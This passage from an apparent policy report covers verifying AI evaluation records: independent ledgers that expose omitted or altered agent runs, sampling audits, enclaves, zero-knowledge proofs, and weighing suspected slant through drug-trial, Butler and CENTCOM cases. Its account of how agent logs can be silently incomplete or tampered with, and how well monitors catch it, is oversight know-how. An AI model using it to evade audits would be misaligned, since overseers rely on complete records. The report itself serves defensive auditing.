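Records can also lose material by accident. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects a reply in which the model requests several actions at once, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked actions that the model had requested, though each record looked complete.

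### Finding the runs that nobody entered

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a short proof that a log written by one party isn't enough to show that the log is complete. The log would be the same whether it covered everything the party did or the party also did something it left out, so no method of reading it can tell the two cases apart. A checker needs a second record, written by somebody else.

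Dai and colleagues built an audit trail for coding agents. They logged all traffic between the harness and the model, and every process the agent started, in a ledger that the harness couldn't reach. They then compared the ledger with the harness's own record. Anything that appeared only in the ledger had been omitted from the record, and anything that appeared only in the record had been invented or altered. On runs for which they had fixed the rules in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 planted changes, and its check for invented or altered material raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records. The ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the records, though in principle it needs only 1.08 times as much. It was larger because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and Dai and colleagues kept every version. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so nobody yet knows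 how well the method works on runs that take a day.

A capability test leaves other independent records. An outside evaluator usually reaches a model through the developer's servers, which can log every request. Dai and colleagues retrieved a model provider's copies of 708 requests and replies, and every one matched the researchers' ledger exactly. When a developer tests its own model, the computing bill may be the best independent record.

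Suppose a trail lists 300 runs that used 600 million tokens, but the bill shows 780 million. At 2 million tokens a run, the gap is equivalent to 90 missing runs. The testers may have an ordinary explanation, such as software trials or another team using the same account, and they should be able to document it. The check works best for long runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so a thirteenth run would have added about 8% to the total. A few hundred short questions would use too few tokens to distinguish from ordinary discrepancies.

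Zhao and colleagues use three verdicts for claims about agents, which can also be applied to the claim "we have reported every run". One confirmed run that is missing from the report contradicts the claim. Supporting it requires an independent record that would have shown any missing run. Without either, the claim is undecidable, and the checker should name the record that would settle it. Zhao and colleagues accept a server run by another team in the same company as independent. A minister who suspects the whole company may want the cloud provider's records instead.

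### How many runs to check

With a complete list of runs, a checker can examine a random sample instead of every run. If the testers wrongly excluded 5% of all runs, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one of those exclusions, because the probability of missing them in all 60 draws is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%.

| Share of runs wrongly excluded | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
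|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

The sample size hardly depends on the length of the list, so the method takes little work even for large evaluations. If the testers labelled their exclusions, the checker can read all of those first. The random sample is for finding exclusions labelled as something else, such as successful runs filed as "software trials".

Dropping even 5% of runs can matter. If a model succeeded in 300 of 1,000 runs and the testers dropped 50 of the successes, its score would fall from 30% to 26%, perhaps just under a threshold.

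The checker also has to recognise a wrongly excluded run when reading it. A checker that spots only half of them has a 78% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 60, and needs a sample of 119 to get back to 95%. The real share may be lower than half. Dai and colleagues asked AI models and people whether records of agents' runs had been altered. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the clean ones. Human readers, deciding by a majority of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones. Judging whether a run was wrongly excluded is a different task, and a written reason for the exclusion makes it easier, but careful reading alone is not a dependable check.

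The auditor must choose the sample after the testers have closed the list of runs. If the testers know which 60 runs the auditor will read, they can make sure those are in order. A sample of any size will miss runs that aren't on the list.

### Secure hardware

An outsider often can't inspect a trail because the developer won't reveal the model and the evaluator won't reveal the questions. Some processors can set aside an encrypted area of memory, called an *enclave*, that the computer's owner can't read or alter. The processor signs a statement, called an *attestation*, of which software it loaded there. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used this to tie a score to a particular model and test. The developer loads the encrypted model, the auditor loads the encrypted questions and scoring code, and the enclave publishes the score with hashes of all three.

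The prototype ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. The paper's text gives 21.7 times, which matches the ratio to its price for a general-purpose processor without an enclave. The prototype was also about 110 times slower.

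Newer hardware has removed most of this slowdown. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that secure mode on a single AI chip made responses about 21% to 30% slower. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes later chips with encrypted links between them. Large models need these links because they don't fit on one chip.

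In August 2026 Google tried double-blind evaluation on one of its commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google couldn't see the test prompts, and the evaluators couldn't see the model's parameters (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the model with unpublished prompts (OpenMined, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*). An earlier trial with Anthropic and the British institute had used only public data and GPT-2, an old public model. NIST announced that the American testing centre would also work with OpenMined, the non-profit that supplied the software (*CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*).

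The pilot mainly protects against contamination, because the developer never sees the questions and so can't train a model on them. It ran in Google's own cloud, so the evaluators had to trust the hardware and its attestations. Flash-Lite is one of Google's lighter models, and testing a flagship agent for days inside an enclave would be a much larger job.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a file that lets anyone confirm that a stated calculation gave a stated result, without seeing the secret numbers that went into it. It doesn't require trust in a chip maker. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used such proofs to certify evaluation results from a private model in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. For a toy language model with 250,000 parameters, one step of output took about 46 minutes (2,781 seconds) to prove and required a 219-gigabyte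 file. Checking the proof took under three seconds.

Proofs have since become much faster to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that the zkLLM system can prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model in just under 15 minutes. *Sable* (2026) is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token on a 32-billion-parameter model, partly because it uses a faster processor, but it doesn't yet hide the model's parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) saves far more time by committing to the whole calculation and opening only one path through it for inspection.

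Full proofs are still too slow for long tests. Astra's median run on Zero Energy was 73.1 million tokens long. At zkLLM's rate, proving that many tokens would take one processor about 330 days. At *Sable*'s rate it would take 13 to 20 days, ignoring the extra time needed for long inputs. Astra is presumably much larger than either test model, so its proofs would take longer.

Proofs and attestations rule out a made-up score, but they don't rule out selective reporting. A tester could obtain valid proofs for ten different setups and publish only the best result. Readers would know how many setups the tester had tried only if every run went into a log that outsiders could read.

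### What testing software records today

*Every Eval Ever* is a shared file format for test results, with a public database. Its purpose is to make scores from different sources comparable. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, describe five blocks of information:

- who produced the result, and whether they developed the model
- which model they tested, and through which company or software they ran it
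- the settings, such as temperature
- the scores, with what each one measures and how uncertain it is
- optionally, a file with the prompt, output and score for every item, and for agents the full record of their actions

Converters can fill in the format from the logs of Inspect AI, HELM and lm-eval-harness, three widely used testing programs. Contributors can't alter a record once it is in the database, so they have to file corrections separately, which keeps disagreements visible. For example, the database holds two scores for the same LLaMA model on a knowledge test, 63.7 and 48.8, which differ because the testers used different testing programs.

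The format can hold much more than it requires. A copy of its specification on Hugging Face requires only six fields: the version of the format, an identifier, the time somebody collected the result, its source, the model and the results. The settings and the time of the test are optional. Batzner and colleagues accept partial records because a stricter rule would shut out most existing results. That is reasonable for a public database, but a regulator would need to make the optional fields compulsory.

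Even a complete audit trail describes one run that somebody chose to submit. It won't show abandoned runs or who rewrote the summary. Logs for agents are weaker still. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

### Who can read it, and what it leaves out

A full trail contains trade secrets, employees' names and sometimes instructions that could help somebody build a weapon, so few people can be allowed to see all of it. Testers can black out a dangerous passage in the public copy and publish its hash, which lets an inspector with clearance later confirm that the passage they are shown is the original. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of every entry and lets the owner reveal them one at a time. The owner may reveal only the convenient entries, so the inspector should choose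 which ones to see.

Volume is a harder problem. The 73.1 million tokens are about 55 million words, at three quarters of a word per token, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 3,650 hours to read them. Much of that is probably the same history, fed back to the model at each step, but even a tenth of it would take nine weeks of full-time reading. Nobody will read all 12 runs, but a checker can read a random sample of runs, every exclusion, and the history of the few sentences that the decision depends on.

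Staff who know that an inspector may read their messages can settle awkward questions by phone. The trail would then show that a sentence changed on 17 April, but contain no reason or only a bland one. Recording every conversation would probably make this worse. A narrower rule, requiring a written reason whenever someone excludes a run or changes a conclusion, gives people less to avoid and makes a missing reason easy to notice. METR saw only a summary of Anthropic's follow-up messages about its staff survey. The messages themselves would have shown whether anyone had pressed employees to change their answers.

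A complete and accurate trail can still describe an inadequate test. South and colleagues write that an attested evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A checker can learn from the trail how many days the testers had, how many prompts they tried and where they stopped, but not what the model would have done with more testing. For example, logs could have shown GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly hitting the 300-turn limit in OpenAI's hacking test, but it took further runs to show that the model could score about twice as high.

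## What follows when a slant is suspected but nothing false or deliberate can be shown?

After every check, a principal may still be left with a pattern that points one way, no false sentence and no sign that anyone meant it. What to do next depends on three questions, each of which needs different evidence:

- *Direction:* do the source's errors lean one way? Comparisons with other sources can show this.
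- *Size:* how far do they lean? The same comparisons can show this if they record the gap each time.
- *Intent:* did anyone mean it? Only evidence of what people knew and wanted can show this, such as messages, drafts and testimony.

Someone deciding whether to buy, restrict or release a system needs to know the direction and size of the slant. Intent matters when deciding whether to punish people or trust the source again.

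### Updating on 15 out of 20

Suppose a ministry buys AI systems for clerical work and relies on one supplier's test scores. An official starts with a 20% belief that the scores are slanted upward, then finds 20 independent comparisons with outside testers. The supplier's score is higher in 15 of them. The official assumes that a slanted supplier would score higher 75% of the time and an unslanted one 50% of the time. The *likelihood ratio* says how many times more probable the pattern is with a slant than without one:

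(0.75 / 0.5)¹⁵ × (0.25 / 0.5)⁵ ≈ 14

The starting odds are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying them by the unrounded ratio, 13.7, gives odds of about 3.4, which is a probability of about 77%. Small changes in the count make a large difference, and so does the starting belief:

| Comparisons in which the supplier is higher | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% | Belief, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
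| 10 of 20 | 0.06 | 1% | 0.3% |
| 12 of 20 | 0.5 | 11% | 3% |
| 14 of 20 | 4.6 | 53% | 19% |
| 15 of 20 | 14 | 77% | 42% |
| 16 of 20 | 41 | 91% | 68% |

On the official's assumptions, a 15–5 split leaves a 23% chance that the supplier is unslanted, not the 4% that the sign test's *p* ≈ 0.04 might suggest. If shared software makes the 20 comparisons worth only four independent ones, with the supplier higher in three, the official's belief in a slant rises only from 20% to 30%.

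None of this separates a dishonest supplier from one whose methods honestly differ. Suppose the official's initial 20% consisted of 15% for an honest difference in method and 5% for deliberate slant. Both predict the same pattern, so both grow by the same factor:

| Explanation | Before | After 15 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No slant | 80% | 23% |
| Slant from an honest difference in method | 15% | 58% |
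| Deliberate slant | 5% | 19% |

Deliberate slant is now more likely, but only because slant of any kind is more likely. An honest explanation for a slant is still three times as likely as a dishonest one. To change that ratio, the official needs evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other, such as a message asking testers to drop a bad run.

The official can estimate the size of a suspected slant without showing that anything was false or deliberate. Say the supplier's scores average 4 points above the outsiders', with a 95% range of 1 to 7. The supplier now reports that a new system completes 85% of tasks, with a range of 81% to 89%, and the ministry requires 80%. Subtracting the average gap gives 81%. The two uncertainties, 4 points and 3 points either way, combine to give a margin of √(4² + 3²) = 5 points. The corrected range is therefore 76% to 86%, so the system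 no longer clearly meets the requirement.

This correction treats the outsiders' scores as the right ones. If the ministry would use the supplier's own settings, the supplier's score may be the better guide. The official should therefore find out what those settings are before subtracting anything.

### A lean in drug research that quality checks don't explain

Medicine has a well-studied case of slant with no identified culprit. Researchers have repeatedly compared company-funded drug studies with those funded in other ways. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh and colleagues, combined the evidence from 75 such papers. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers together compared more than 8,000 trials.

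Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Their conclusions also matched their own results less often. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the difference in results and low for the difference in conclusions.

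Reviewers normally check how a study assigned patients to treatments, whether it kept track of them and whether it left out planned outcomes. Cochrane found no difference on these points between industry studies and other studies. Industry studies did better on *blinding*, which means keeping people unaware of who is getting which treatment. Cochrane concluded that there seems to be an industry bias that the standard checks can't explain. An AI developer's report could likewise pass every item on a checklist and still be slanted.

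Cochrane could reach this conclusion because it examined the direction and size of the difference across many studies and did not try to establish motive. Its finding doesn't show that any particular trial was slanted. Even if slant explains the whole gap, it accounts for only about a fifth of the favourable industry results (1 − 1/1.27), and nobody can tell which ones. Some of the gap may have another cause, because companies choose which drugs to test and may pick the ones most likely to succeed.

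A reader can still use the finding. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the review, wants the tools for assessing drug studies to take the source of funding into account (University of Sydney, 2017). This would apply to every sponsored study, so it would not single out any one company.

### Pushed to the limit, but not beyond

In February 2004 Tony Blair's government appointed a committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, to review British intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. Its task included comparing what the agencies had said about Iraq before the 2003 invasion with what investigators found afterwards. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Stinson, 2004) reports that the committee found "serious flaws" in the intelligence the government had used to justify the war. Some important claims from agents in Iraq had since proved unreliable, and the agencies had withdrawn them.

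The committee did not find that politicians had deliberately distorted anything. In the Acronym Institute's summary of the report, the intelligence had gone to its "outer limits" but not beyond them. A search for false statements will always miss this kind of slant. Suppose a summary makes five claims, and for each there is a one in ten chance that the truth is as alarming as the summary suggests. Each claim is just about defensible, but if the five are independent, the chance that they are all that alarming is one in 100,000. Real claims about one country's weapons are related, so the true chance would be higher, but a reader who accepts all five as stated will still be badly misled.

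The raw material had included warnings. According to openDemocracy's *The Butler report*, the committee stressed that assessments rest on a balance of probabilities and almost always come with careful caveats, which a summary can easily lose.

*What the Butler Committee Saw* reports that when a journalist asked who was to blame, Butler replied that there was "no single individual" and called it a collective operation. His committee said that John Scarlett, who had chaired the body that approved the assessments, should still take up his new post as head of MI6, but it wanted future holders of such posts to be "demonstrably beyond influence". This changed the rule for Scarlett's successors without accusing him of having given way to pressure.

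Blair told MPs the same day that the government fully accepted the report's conclusions (Hansard, 2004). Accepting them was probably easier because they blamed no individual. But collective blame gives individuals little reason to behave differently next time, so any improvement depends entirely on the new rule.

### Two inquiries into one command

US Central Command, or CENTCOM, runs American military operations in the Middle East. In May 2015 an analyst there complained that senior intelligence officers were rewriting assessments of the war against the Islamic State. He said they made Iraqi forces, which the United States was training, look more successful than they were and the enemy look weaker than it was. Two official inquiries into the complaint reached different findings.

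The House Joint Task Force (2016), three members of Congress appointed by committee chairmen, compared CENTCOM's assessments with those of other intelligence agencies and with what later happened. Across four campaigns in Iraq, CENTCOM was consistently more optimistic than the other agencies, and usually more optimistic than events justified. CENTCOM's leaders often relied on reports from forces in the field when they changed an analyst's assessment. In its interviews, the task force heard of no case in which such reports had made an assessment more pessimistic.

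The task force had limited evidence and called its findings initial. It interviewed five of the command's analysts, and four more declined. The Defense Department insisted on having officials in the room and supplied only part of the material the task force requested.

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (2017) drew on 152 interviews and a search of more than 17 million files. The inspector general counted intelligence as falsified only if somebody wrote or edited it knowing it was inaccurate, so an assessment could be completely wrong without being falsified. The investigation found no falsification and no "systematic or intentional distortion".

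Some of his evidence still supports the task force. Officials elsewhere disagreed about CENTCOM's assessments, but several thought them more optimistic than their own. One said the assessments were mostly within the feasible range but probably at the "most aspirational side of the spectrum", which is very similar to the British committee's phrase "outer limits".

The inspector general also tested the direction of the editing. His staff took a random sample of 140 reports and compared the first draft of each with the final version, which they could do for 137. They counted how the changes affected the picture of the enemy:

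| Changes between first draft and final version | Enemy looks stronger | Enemy looks weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Reports whose overall tone changed | 9 | 5 |
| Individual edits that affected tone | 15 | 30 |

The first row counts against the complaint, and the second supports it. The inspector general found the 9–5 split statistically significant at the 90% level, but not the 30–15 split. A simple sign test gives the opposite results, with *p* ≈ 0.42 for the first and *p* ≈ 0.04 for the second. His method accounted for the mix of reports and for reports that nobody had changed. The sign test ignores both, and wrongly treats several edits to the same report as independent. Because two reasonable methods disagree, the sample is weak evidence either way.

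The comparison also could not detect some kinds of slant. The inspector general found that some analysts had censored themselves by not submitting assessments they thought would clash with their leaders' views. Comparing the first draft with the final version won't reveal that slant, because it is already in the first draft. Nor would the comparison show whether leaders demanded more proof for bad news than for good, as some analysts alleged and others denied. Anthropic's one-sided follow-up to its staff survey had a similar weakness.

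Intent was harder still to establish. In one case an editor changed "flee" to "leave", and in another "slow progress" became "deliberate progress". Witnesses who defended the leaders said the leaders wanted unemotional language that matched military doctrine, while critics said they were softening bad news. The edits fit both accounts. Of the 32 sampled reports with edits that affected tone, the inspector general could identify who made the changes, or at what level, in only nine, and the reason in only one.

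So the two inquiries partly answered different questions. The task force mainly asked whether the finished assessments were slanted, while the inspector general mainly asked whether anyone had misbehaved. But they also disagreed about the direction of any slant, and their reports don't settle which was right. The task force's comparison with other agencies could detect slant introduced at any stage, but it covered only some of the material. The inspector general used a more representative random sample but could detect only what changed between drafts.

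Short summaries lost these distinctions. Garamone's headline, *DoD Investigation Clears Central Command Intelligence Leaders*, is fair on misconduct but could easily leave a reader thinking that nothing had been wrong. Government Executive's *Pentagon Watchdog Clears CENTCOM Intel Officers of ‘Cooking the Books’* (2017) reports that leading members of the House security committees instead stressed that the inspector general had confirmed "numerous problems". At a hearing recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Inspector General Report* (2017), the chairwoman asked the acting inspector general, Glenn Fine, whether he had said that the leaders distorted intelligence. He replied that his office had found a perception of distortion, but no systematic or intentional distortion.

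Despite the disagreement, Fine told the hearing that many of his recommendations were consistent with the task force's. His 29 recommendations included giving analysts an anonymous way to raise concerns, requiring them to consider alternative explanations, and putting the review process in writing. CENTCOM's new commander called the allegations unsubstantiated and said his staff were already acting on the recommendations.

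### Responses short of an accusation

A response is worth making if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost or harm. Suppose a slanted score would lead the ministry to waste £2 million on a bad purchase. Asking the supplier for omitted results costs £1,000 in staff time and has a 10% chance of preventing the mistake. If there is a slant, asking saves an expected £200,000, so it is worth doing when the chance of a slant is above 0.5%. A second report costs £150,000 and has a 50% chance of preventing the mistake, so it is worth commissioning when the chance of a slant is above 15%. If a wrong accusation of deceit does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the ministry would have to be at least 90% sure before making one.

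| Response | Probability required | Probability after 15 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for omitted results | 0.5% that there is a slant | 77% |
| Commission a second report | 15% that there is a slant | 77% |
| Accuse the supplier of deceit | 90% that the slant is deliberate | 19% |

The figures are invented, but the order would stay the same even if they changed a lot. The two responses that take little effort are worth trying even on a modest belief that there is a slant, and the ministry had enough reason to try both before it saw any comparisons.

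The official can send the supplier the 20 comparisons and ask which settings it used and which runs it left out. An honest supplier can answer without defending its character. Sending the comparisons also makes intent easier to judge later. The supplier may not know beforehand that its scores run high, but if it keeps publishing them in the same way without explanation after seeing the comparisons, it is doing so knowingly.

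One response is to correct the wording. A reader can object to a sentence without criticising its author, as METR did with Anthropic's account of its staff survey. In the ministry's report, "the system completes 85% of tasks" could become "the system completed 85% of tasks in the supplier's test, using the supplier's settings". This keeps the number but shows the minister that it came from the supplier.

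The official's briefing can state a wider uncertainty by giving the corrected range of 76% to 86% beside the supplier's 81% to 89%, with a sentence on the past gap. The correction should move the range in the direction the evidence points. Widening it on both sides would suggest that the system might be even better than the supplier claims, which the comparisons give no reason to think.

The ministry should commission a second report from a team with different methods and interests. It should also decide in advance what it will do if the reports disagree, because otherwise it may believe whichever one suits it.

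The ministry could **change the process** for every supplier, which avoids accusing any one of them. It could require every report to list all runs, and every summary to name the person who approved it. CENTCOM's troubles suggest also requiring the same amount of proof for welcome and unwelcome findings. This is easy to check if reviewers record each request for more evidence and whether the finding was welcome. These changes won't fix a report the minister already has, so the ministry may also need one of the other responses.

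### Accusing too soon, or waiting too long

A wrong accusation can harm the people who rely on an evaluator's reports as well as the evaluator. Analysts at CENTCOM held back assessments because of what they believed their leaders wanted, although the inspector general found no intent to distort. AI evaluators could react to an accusation in the same way. Suppose an evaluator's scores run 3 points too high, and the ministry subtracts 3 points to correct them. After a public accusation, the evaluator becomes cautious and reports scores 5 points lower than before, which makes them 2 points too low. If the ministry keeps subtracting 3 points, its estimate will be 5 points too low, which is larger than the evaluator's original error and in the opposite direction.

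Questioning can do the same damage if it always pushes in one direction. An evaluator who has to defend every high score but never a low one will learn to report low scores, even if the questions are polite. A ministry can avoid this by questioning some results at random, including ones it likes. Once a source has changed its methods, the ministry should also stop applying the old correction and start a new set of comparisons.

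A false charge could drive one of the few qualified evaluators out of the work and make others keep their doubts to themselves. It would also make the accuser's next complaint easier for developers to dismiss.

These are reasons to set a high standard for accusations, but they don't justify doing nothing until somebody proves intent. At CENTCOM, the first complaint came in May 2015. That December, senior officials received a survey in which about 40% of the command's analysts and managers who responded reported an attempt to distort or suppress analysis. In August 2016, the House Joint Task Force complained that neither CENTCOM nor the bodies overseeing it had taken any demonstrable steps to improve. The inspector general acknowledged some improvement since 2014, but he didn't publish his findings until January 2017, 20 months after the first complaint.

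OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra about 20 months after announcing o3. A ministry that waited 20 months for a finding on intent would probably have bought the system being evaluated long before then, based on the uncorrected score.
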